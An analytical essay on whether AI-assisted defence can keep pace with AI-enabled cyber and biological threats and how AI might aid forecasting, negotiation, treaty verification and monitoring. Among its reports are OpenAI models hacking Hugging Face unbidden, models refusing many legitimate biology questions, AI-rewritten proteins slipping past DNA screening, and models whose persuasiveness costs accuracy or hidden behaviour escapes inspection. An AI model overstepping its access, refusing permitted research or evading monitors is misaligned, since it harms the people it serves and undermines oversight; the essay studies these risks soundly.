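Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws. He takes this as a sign that the flaws matter less than Anthropic suggested at the launch. He may be right, but attackers would also use few of the flaws if defenders found and repaired them first. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing which flaws attackers would otherwise have found. A small clue is the number of duplicates in Anthropic's list, which rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Garrity attributes the rise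 to other people finding and repairing flaws while they wait in the queue. If that is the reason, people searching independently often find the same flaws. That favours defenders who repair quickly, but it also means that attackers are likely to find the flaws that remain.

### How long does the head start last?

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-assisted attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In their open letter, they call this period "the defenders' window". Some of these companies sell the tools they urge others to adopt, so they aren't neutral. But they would also lose business if customers came to see their models as weapons.

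A few months is a short time to fix software flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. AI models could do very little hacking in those years, so most of this drop had other causes. In the first half of 2025, attackers used nearly a third of newly exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published, according to Garrity's company. Defenders are much slower. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

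Developers can lengthen defenders' head start by restricting who uses their strongest models. In September, OpenAI decided to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic offers vetted security teams three levels of access. On one test of 50 tasks, its safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for those with basic defensive access. The safeguards blocked none for teams allowed to attack systems in order to test them, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

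Those figures show how much depends on the vetting. A safeguard that stops attackers also stops the professionals who imitate them, so Anthropic has to remove it for those professionals and rely on knowing who they are. The organisations that most need help may be the least likely to apply. A small hospital doesn't have a team that tests its systems by attacking them, and it probably can't replace its old equipment even if AI finds every flaw in it.

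The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI tools built for defence may also speed up attacks and shift the balance between attackers and defenders in ways that are hard to predict. This worry is fairly weak when defenders simply get a model before others do. If attackers would get the model anyway, giving it to defenders first is better than giving it to everyone at once. The worry is stronger if a company trains a more dangerous model for the defenders' sake.

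### Attacks and the dispute over Binance

Attackers also use AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. AI models have also caused breaches that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The example of 100 flaws doesn't account for accidents like this, in which the tool's developer becomes the attacker.

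The largest recent case is the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account, which includes a sham job interview, a tampered tool for programmers and one of Binance's internal AI tools. People disagree about how much AI is to blame. Landymore (2026) blames employees who let AI write their code. The security executive Ori Segal argues in an interview with The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI.

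If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI makes attackers more skilful, and better evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to important systems, including tools they bought to save labour or improve security. The theft also began with a deceived person, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't cover deception. People don't have a finite number of flaws that can be found and permanently fixed. But AI can help defend against deception too. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

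A few dramatic cases can't show whether the balance has shifted towards attackers or defenders, and total harm may not show it either. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects to using deaths in conflict to measure the balance in war. Losses to hackers have a similar problem, because they depend on how many people want to attack and how much there is to steal, as well as on how easy attacking is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side is ahead may not be very useful, since people should push the balance towards defence either way.

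### When AI finds a weakness in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics, and a software update can remove them only by changing the method of encryption. The companies told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses.

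Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to the new standards faster. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

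The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories would have found them anyway. The second claim is hard to dismiss, because two companies made such discoveries separately within months. But whether defenders gained time depends on what would have happened otherwise and on how fast they can switch to the new standards. Suppose, with invented dates, that a company would normally have adopted them at the start of 2030 and a hospital at the start of 2035.

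| What happens | When attackers find the weakness | Company exposed for | Hospital exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not improve | 2040 | No time | No time |
| AI improves, and its developers do not look for weaknesses | 2029 | 1 year | 6 years |
| Developers look and give a warning, the company switches in 2027 and the hospital in 2032 | 2028 | No time | 4 years |
| Developers give the same warning, but only the company hurries | 2028 | No time | 7 years |

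The last two rows assume that the warning helps attackers a little by revealing that there is something to find. The warning still removes the company's exposure. It helps the hospital only if the hospital responds, and otherwise it leaves the hospital slightly worse off. So advice and money for slow organisations may matter as much as the discovery.

Defenders gained time if the realistic alternative was the one in the second row, but were left with a problem if it was the one in the first. Both descriptions are partly true. Several laboratories were building models able to find such weaknesses, so it was right to look for them early and give a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for that warning, but they are also among the companies that made AI improve so quickly, so it partly makes up for a danger they helped to bring forward.

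The table also presents the company too favorably in one respect. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can, according to the NSA advisory quoted in Tsai (2026), and switching in 2027 will not protect messages copied in 2026. Telling a government first is also not a purely defensive step, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. Telling the government was probably still the best choice available, since it could coordinate the switch, and publishing the methods would have helped every attacker at once. The coordination did not go smoothly, however. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

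Defenders were lucky to have a replacement for the old cryptographic methods, because governments and companies had spent years preparing for quantum computers. That preparation was an example of differential technological development that turned out to protect against a different danger. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. In response, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July 2026 that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks. Engineers are in the middle of replacing the old methods, he explains, so AI can test the new ones before everyone depends on them (quoted in Willison 2026). The exception, he says, would be if AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on.

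Nobody has shown that this will happen, but AI has already slightly reduced confidence in the replacements. In a separate result published a few days before the joint announcement of 5 December, Anthropic weakened the mathematical case for two of the main post-quantum standards. It found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Organisations therefore have a reason to build systems whose encryption they can easily change again. If AI did break the new standards, defenders would have fewer tested alternatives, and an early warning would help them much less.

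## Can AI-assisted defence keep up with AI-assisted biological threats?

AI speeds up only part of biological defence. A software company that has repaired a flaw can send the repair to millions of customers overnight, but people have to test a vaccine on volunteers, make it in a factory, keep it cold and inject each recipient. Most of this takes about as long however good the design is.

Attackers also have physical work to do. They need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and they have to work in secret. But they don't have to prove that anything is safe, and a contagious agent spreads without their help, while defenders may have to reach billions of people.

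### From a sequence to a vaccine

Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, so they are a good case for examining how much time AI could save. Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The table shows the number of days since then, using dates that the manufacturers and the British government announced at the time. The last row is approximate and uses vaccination counts from Our World in Data.

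| Step | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|
| Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 2 |
| The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their large trials | 198 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| Half the world's people have had a first dose | about 660 |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, after scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only those two days. With an unfamiliar pathogen, the earlier research might be the longest step. Researchers spent four decades looking for an HIV vaccine without finding one, and manufacturing was not the obstacle. AI could therefore save the most time on the pathogens that scientists understand least.

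The large trials took 128 of the 326 days. Volunteers needed two doses, three or four weeks apart. Researchers then had to wait for enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, and regulators wanted to see whether side effects appeared later. AI can help choose trial sites and prepare the paperwork, but it can't speed up volunteers' immune responses.

In 2021, Britain and the other G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Counting from the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence, meeting that target would have saved 226 days in 2020. Much of the saving would come from work before an outbreak, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and agreeing on trial rules. AI could help develop the prototypes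 now.

The mission's target does not include the time needed for mass vaccination, however. After the British authorisation, it took about 334 more days for half the world to get a first dose. At the same pace, a vaccine authorised on day 100 would have reached half the world on about day 434 instead of day 660. Cutting development time by more than two-thirds would therefore have cut the whole wait by only a third. Even on day 660, fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries had had a dose, largely because richer countries had bought the early supplies, a problem that a better vaccine design would not have solved.

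### The rest of the chain

Vaccines come late in a longer chain of defences, and AI can help at every stage of it.

| Stage | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Comparing orders with known threats, checking customers | Getting every supplier to screen properly |
| Detection | Spotting an unfamiliar sequence in a sample | Collecting and sequencing samples |
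| Diagnosis | Designing a test | Making millions of reliable kits |
| Countermeasures | Designing vaccines, antibodies and drugs | Trials in people |
| Manufacture | Planning production, finding faults | Building factories, obtaining ingredients |
| Distribution | Forecasting demand, planning deliveries | Transport, refrigeration, staff, public trust |

Detection may offer the largest gain for the least physical work, because early warning gives every later stage more time. If infections double every week, noticing an outbreak two weeks sooner means facing a quarter as many infections. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI is fundamentally changing how people develop disease surveillance systems. But AI can only detect a pathogen in sewage if someone has sampled the sewage.

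A simple physical fault can cancel out the time saved by designing a diagnostic test quickly. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed its COVID-19 test in days, but the tests it sent to laboratories in February 2020 had a faulty component, and many laboratories waited weeks for a working replacement.

### Stopping dangerous orders

Since the later defences are slow, it is important to prevent an attack. Scientists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it to order. Before shipping it, the company uses software to compare the order with a database of known toxins and pathogens, and staff check who the customer is. IFP, an American think tank, considers this the most promising place to intervene while people build better defences, because an order shows both what somebody wants and who they are. By its count, fewer than 50 people in the world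 work on the problem full-time.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI could get around this screening software. AI rewrites a protein's sequence in a way meant to preserve what the protein does, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares to paraphrasing a sentence. Software that looks for familiar sequences might then miss the rewritten version.

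In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four screening tools on more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. They generated the variants with AI, on computers only. The tools reliably recognised the original proteins but missed many of the variants, and one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The researchers warned the suppliers confidentially and helped them write patches before publishing.

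eWeek reports that the average detection rate rose to 72% after the upgrades. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2025), gives 97%, but only for variants that computer measures rated more likely to keep working. The 97% figure is more useful because a variant that doesn't work poses no threat, but it still means that about 3% of the more worrying variants go undetected.

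It is uncertain whether those 3% would work, because the team made none of them. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig raised this objection in heise online's *Study*, adding that producing dangerous proteins still takes much expertise. A later laboratory study tested the whole process with harmless proteins, and its results suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the patched software.

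Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave the four tools a harder test and concluded that patched software is effective against the protein design tools now in wide use, though two of the four needed newer versions to do well. But the software still works by comparing sequences with known threats, so Wittmann and colleagues expect it to become useless if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble any of them. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does, as *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes. Nobody has a version ready for daily use, and building one will probably require the same kind of AI that could design those proteins.

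A small group with access to the right companies made the repair before any known attack. It's one of the clearest successes in using AI to find a danger early. A much older weakness may matter more, though. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test that needed no AI. An invented organisation with no laboratory placed an order that suppliers should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's biosecurity consortium.

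False alarms may be one reason screening is hard to do well. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study in which a standard comparison tool wrongly linked a sequence to a dangerous organism or toxin in 34% of its results on average. Someone has to investigate each alarm, which takes time, and a company that does so carefully loses customers to one that doesn't. AI could make the checking cheaper. Laws that applied to every supplier would remove the advantage of skipping it. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening.

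### Designing proteins for medicine and for harm

Designing a protein used to require specialised software. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins through reasoning and code. The researchers found evidence of binding across five targets in laboratory tests.

A protein that attaches to the surface of a virus may stop it from entering cells. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have already designed such proteins against influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19. They can also capture a pathogen in a sample, which makes it easier to detect. The same paper warns that design tools could help someone create new toxins or get past diagnostic tests. A Google DeepMind researcher said that information AI uses to make a vaccine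 can also "create a bioweapon" (quoted from the Financial Times in Chivers (2026), *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*).

Developers can filter requests and check customers, but they can't train a model to understand how proteins work only for good purposes, so the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's results are still far from either a weapon or a medicine, because somebody still has to make the designed proteins and test which of them work. Defenders have an advantage at this stage, since a drug company can work openly and use as many laboratories as it can pay for. They then lose much of that advantage during months of trials that an attacker can skip.

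### How much does AI help attackers now?

In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports AI Security Institute findings that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes.

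The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is more worrying. SecureBio tested OpenAI's model in mid-2026 with its biological filters switched off. The model got the highest score SecureBio had yet recorded on three of its four knowledge tests and did very well at several longer tasks, such as running protein-design software. OpenAI has since released stronger models. Neither assessment shows how much a model would help an untrained person in a real laboratory, where experiments fail for undocumented reasons.

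*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), argues that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories together are giving more people capabilities that only state programmes used to have. Automation matters especially because a robot that can carry out an experiment supplies some of the practical skill that a chatbot's user lacks. Automation would also speed up defenders' laboratories.

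Different attackers also call for different defences. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker. A government with its own laboratories can mostly get around such obstacles, so stopping it depends on deterrence. AI probably changes the danger from lone attackers and small groups more than the danger from states, which could already hire experts.

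### Have limits on access held?

Most specialised biological models have no documented safeguards to test. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites an Epoch AI database that covered 1,196 such models in February 2026. Only 3.2% of them, about 38, had any documented safeguards, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. About one in five was adapted from an earlier model, so a lack of safeguards tends to carry over. Many of these models are probably harmless, but a developer can't recall a dangerous one once people have downloaded it.

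Even strict limits on specialised tools might not achieve much by themselves. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did well at reproducing published biological AI tools. If a general model can rebuild a tool from its description, withholding the original causes less delay than it used to, and the safeguards on the general model matter more.

Those safeguards do stop some people. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, but Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that it did so voluntarily and that no law provides similar protection. The five cases show that monitoring can work, but not how many other cases it missed or what people do with models whose developers don't monitor their use.

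Limits on what models will answer also hinder defenders. In another evaluation, SecureBio found that two leading models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in tests of human pathology and molecular biology. A vaccine researcher may need answers to the same questions. Developers are trying to solve this by vetting users, as they do in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for its life-sciences model. Vetting is harder in biology in one way, because the people in Anthropic's five cases were scientists, and a vetting system would look for a laboratory job as a sign that a user is legitimate.

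### Building the slow defences first

Cotra predicts that AI will help with defence and thinks people should plan around that, though it isn't guaranteed. She told 80,000 Hours that in many cases people should specialise now in the work that will be hardest for AI later, so she would start stockpiling immediately. It's much harder to train a model to manage thousands of people for a year while they carry out a plan than to train it to write plans that readers like. Wiblin imagined an AI that invents the perfect protective device and tells people to make ten billion of them, but can't help with the manufacturing.

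This affects how funders should spend their money. Cotra has also considered whether a foundation should keep billions of dollars ready to buy AI labour when it becomes most useful. Waiting may be sensible for research, which funders could then buy quickly, but it would be a mistake for masks, because factories have to make them before anyone can buy them.

A more optimistic view is that defenders don't need to keep up with AI-designed pathogens. A vaccine works against a particular disease, but air filters and good masks stop particles whatever they contain. Far-ultraviolet light, which barely penetrates skin or eyes, can inactivate many kinds of airborne microbe in an occupied room. Buterin's interest in cleaner indoor air fits this approach. If buildings already had these protections, an attacker would gain little from a clever new design, and the defence would start to work before anyone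 had identified the pathogen.

Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. If masks prevent half of those infections and cleaner air prevents 40% of the rest, each person infects 0.9 others (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak shrinks without a vaccine. But if each person would have infected ten others, the same measures reduce that number to three, and the outbreak keeps growing. Physical barriers favour defenders against most airborne diseases, but not "whatever the pathogen". They do much less against diseases that spread through food, insects or close contact at home, where few people would wear a mask all day.

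Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce some ozone, which is bad for the lungs, and it's hard to measure how many infections they prevent in a real building because people also catch diseases elsewhere. A great many lamps would be needed, and even if each measure is cheap per person, fitting out a country's schools, hospitals and offices would take years, so this plan needs an early start as much as Cotra's stockpiles do. Reusable masks are the easiest part. If a vaccine came as fast as the first one for COVID-19, a nurse who uses one disposable mask a day would need 326 of them before it arrived, but could get through the same period with one reusable mask and some spare filters.

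Barriers that slow an outbreak but can't stop it still make AI's help more valuable. Suppose 1,000 people have caught a new disease when doctors notice it, and the total doubles every week. After 100 days it would be about 20 million. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to four weeks, the total would be about 12,000 after 100 days and about 3.2 million after 326. A vaccine that would have come too late with weekly doubling could then still protect nearly everyone.

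## Can AI help institutions govern AI without weakening human control?

Better alignment, software repairs and stockpiled masks widen what Carlsmith calls the safety range. Governments and companies also have to judge how close they are to the edge of that range, and stop in time. AI could help them forecast what is coming, agree on limits with rivals, check that everyone respects those limits, and monitor AI systems and the people who use them. Each of these jobs gives AI some influence over human decisions.

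### Forecasting

If a government knew what next year's models could do, it could prepare for them this year. Forethought adds that a forecasting system with a strong record might give rivals a shared view of the future, which would make it easier for them to agree.

AI has very quickly become good at forecasting. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has run contests between a team of the best AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. The table uses figures from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative number means that the AI team did worse.

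| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still have a slight edge, since four of the ten beat every AI system, but nine did in spring. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level on another test with "superforecasters", people chosen for their accurate records. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences between the questions.

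Superforecasters and the best AI systems are both far from perfect at forecasting. The economist Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that answering "50%" to every question on ForecastBench scores 50, while always being certain and right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI systems score 68.8.

The questions are also mostly about the near future. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for forecasting car deliveries, but it could be disastrous when the subject is a technology that might change the world quickly.

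In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the short-run accuracy of 169 experts and superforecasters didn't show whose estimates of unprecedented catastrophe to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 questions with known answers and found no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their views on existential risk. There is little reason to expect an AI's short-run accuracy to show whether to believe its estimates of catastrophe.

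Forecasters have done especially badly on AI itself. The superforecasters in that tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for one very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But extending the trend of an existing benchmark is easier than predicting something that has never happened.

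AI forecasters can also err in the opposite direction. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked them to forecast a range for later case numbers. A public-health measure then brought each epidemic under control. The more capable models were better at spotting the exponential growth, raised their upper estimates to follow it, and ended up further from the truth. When growth was linear, they did better than the less capable models, even though those series also fell sharply.

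Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, its output mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it followed the trend anyway. Its central estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling models that the data showed COVID-19 cases fixed the problem, but similar information didn't help with hyperinflation.

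Yes-or-no questions can hide this fault. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, a model that forecasts 10,000 and a model that forecasts ten billion may both give a probability near 100% and get the same score. Governments thinking about AI face many questions about fast growth that may or may not continue, and they need to know how large the errors could be.

Officials also need to know what would happen if they acted differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. It recommends asking conditional questions, such as how a particular treaty would change AI progress. AI was significantly worse at these questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year before Alexander wrote. The experts he consulted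 thought in November 2026 that it was still worse at them than top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments would pause AI development only after a terrible accident. A forecaster should then give a high chance of catastrophe if there is a pause, because a pause would be a sign that an accident had already happened. An official might wrongly conclude that pauses cause catastrophes. The institute is studying how well AI distinguishes causation from correlation, using a strategy game that researchers can replay with a single change.

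Someone could also manipulate a forecasting system. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that systems that search the open web may pick up fabricated evidence. A company that wanted lighter regulation could publish misleading material for a regulator's system to find, and that company might also have built the system.

Harford's own worry is that even an honest and accurate system could take away much of the value of forecasting, which comes from experts and decision-makers thinking through possible futures together. He cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to make people less politically polarised. An official who only reads the final probability gets none of these benefits. A ministry could keep most of them by having its staff make their own forecasts before they see the AI's, though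 this would take some time.

### Negotiation and common ground

Negotiators often settle for a poor agreement because each new proposal takes weeks of meetings. Vaintrob imagines giving each party an AI delegate with instructions on what the party wants and what the delegate may reveal. The delegates could go through a vast number of proposals, covering many issues at once, and bring back the best for people to accept or reject. For example, two AI companies might find a deal on safety testing that neither had thought of.

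No rival governments or AI companies have reached a major agreement this way. The best-known experiment on a related task tested the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and another predicted how much each member would endorse them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

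The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell after AI-mediated discussion but not after discussion without a mediator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the system at first represented both sides roughly in proportion to their size, but gave minorities too much weight after the round of criticism.

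A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest advantage, and the AI's greater strength is that it can serve thousands of groups at once. But the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. A company that accepts a limit on its next model may lose customers to a rival that breaks its word, however well the statement is drafted.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, since Habermas never held that people should steer a discussion towards agreement. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that when designers choose what to optimise, they are already taking a view of what deliberation should achieve.

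*Habermolt* (2026) proposes handing more of the process to AI. It observes that systems like the Habermas Machine are limited by human attention, because participants still have to read, write and come back, and it proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow far more people to be represented. But in the earlier experiment, participants often changed their own views during the discussion. If only their representatives deliberate, people may receive a compromise without having had a chance to be persuaded of it.

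### When a mediator can also persuade

An AI that understands what would change someone's mind can use that knowledge to do good or harm. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a language model discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The participants' belief in these theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

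*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than many had feared. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

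Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, found that conversations with an AI shifted voters' preferences during real election campaigns. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI, which most voters might not do, so the effect in an actual campaign might be smaller.

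The results should worry anyone who plans to use AI as a neutral mediator. The Habermas Machine looks for a statement that a group will endorse. Its owner could instead have it pick, from the statements the group would endorse, the one closest to the owner's position. Participants might not notice, because either way they would see a fair-sounding text that most of them liked. Letting each side bring its own AI to check the draft would help, as long as the weaker side can afford one that is about as good.

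### Verification

In the earlier stag hunt, two countries would both hold back from building superintelligence if each believed the other was holding back too. Suppose, as before, that a surviving world is worth 1 to a country if it leads and 0.5 if its rival leads, and that extinction is worth 0. Assume that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
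|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

On these numbers, you should hold back if you think your rival is at least 46% likely to hold back too. Suppose your initial estimate is 30%, and an inspector that never accuses an honest country but misses one cheat in five examines your rival and finds nothing. Your estimate should rise to 68% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2)), which is enough to justify holding back. Verification can therefore be useful even when it is far from perfect. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, it would also need to be backed by a penalty for cheating.

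The agreement determines what inspectors have to find. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require countries to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster that small fits in an ordinary room, so inspectors would have to know where almost all advanced chips are.

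Countries also fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. Vaintrob suggests that an AI could examine everything a data centre is doing, report only whether the centre is breaking the agreement, and then, unlike a human inspector, be reset so that it retains nothing else.

Nobody has built such an inspector to a standard that rival states would accept, and it's hard to see who could. If the inspecting country supplies the model, the host will worry that it secretly sends out information, and if the host supplies it, the inspecting country will worry that it has been trained to overlook violations. Both could examine the same model, but researchers can't yet reliably detect hidden behaviour in a model. The host also controls what the inspector sees, and could show it records with no sign of violations while doing prohibited work elsewhere.

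Simpler devices may be easier to trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A device that records how much data passes between chips doesn't have to make judgements, so both sides can inspect its design. But Baker and colleagues say that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents, and that they need safeguards against abuse. For now, AI could probably help most by comparing satellite images, electricity use and chip sales to find signs of an undeclared data centre.

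### Monitoring AI systems and their users

AI companies already use models to monitor other models and to look for dangerous requests. Forethought hopes that AI monitoring could also reveal, without any person reading private data, whether someone is building a weapon. This would avoid some of the usual harm of surveillance.

Dangerous users are rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose 100 people out of 100 million users are planning an attack. A monitor that flags 99% of them, and only 0.1% of everyone else, will flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Someone has to decide which of them to investigate. If a second AI makes that decision, it effectively chooses whom the police visit. The same system could look for a government's critics after a small change to its instructions.

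Monitoring AI agents poses a different difficulty because one model can't watch a company's entire workforce of agents, so many models have to share the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how responsibility gets lost in teams of AI agents. The agents in the study built products rather than monitoring other AI, but an oversight agency staffed by agents could fail in the same way.

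In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. This was impossible with these patients because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

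The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did, by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7. Two less capable models showed little difference. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, so greater capability didn't always make teams worse. An institution can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

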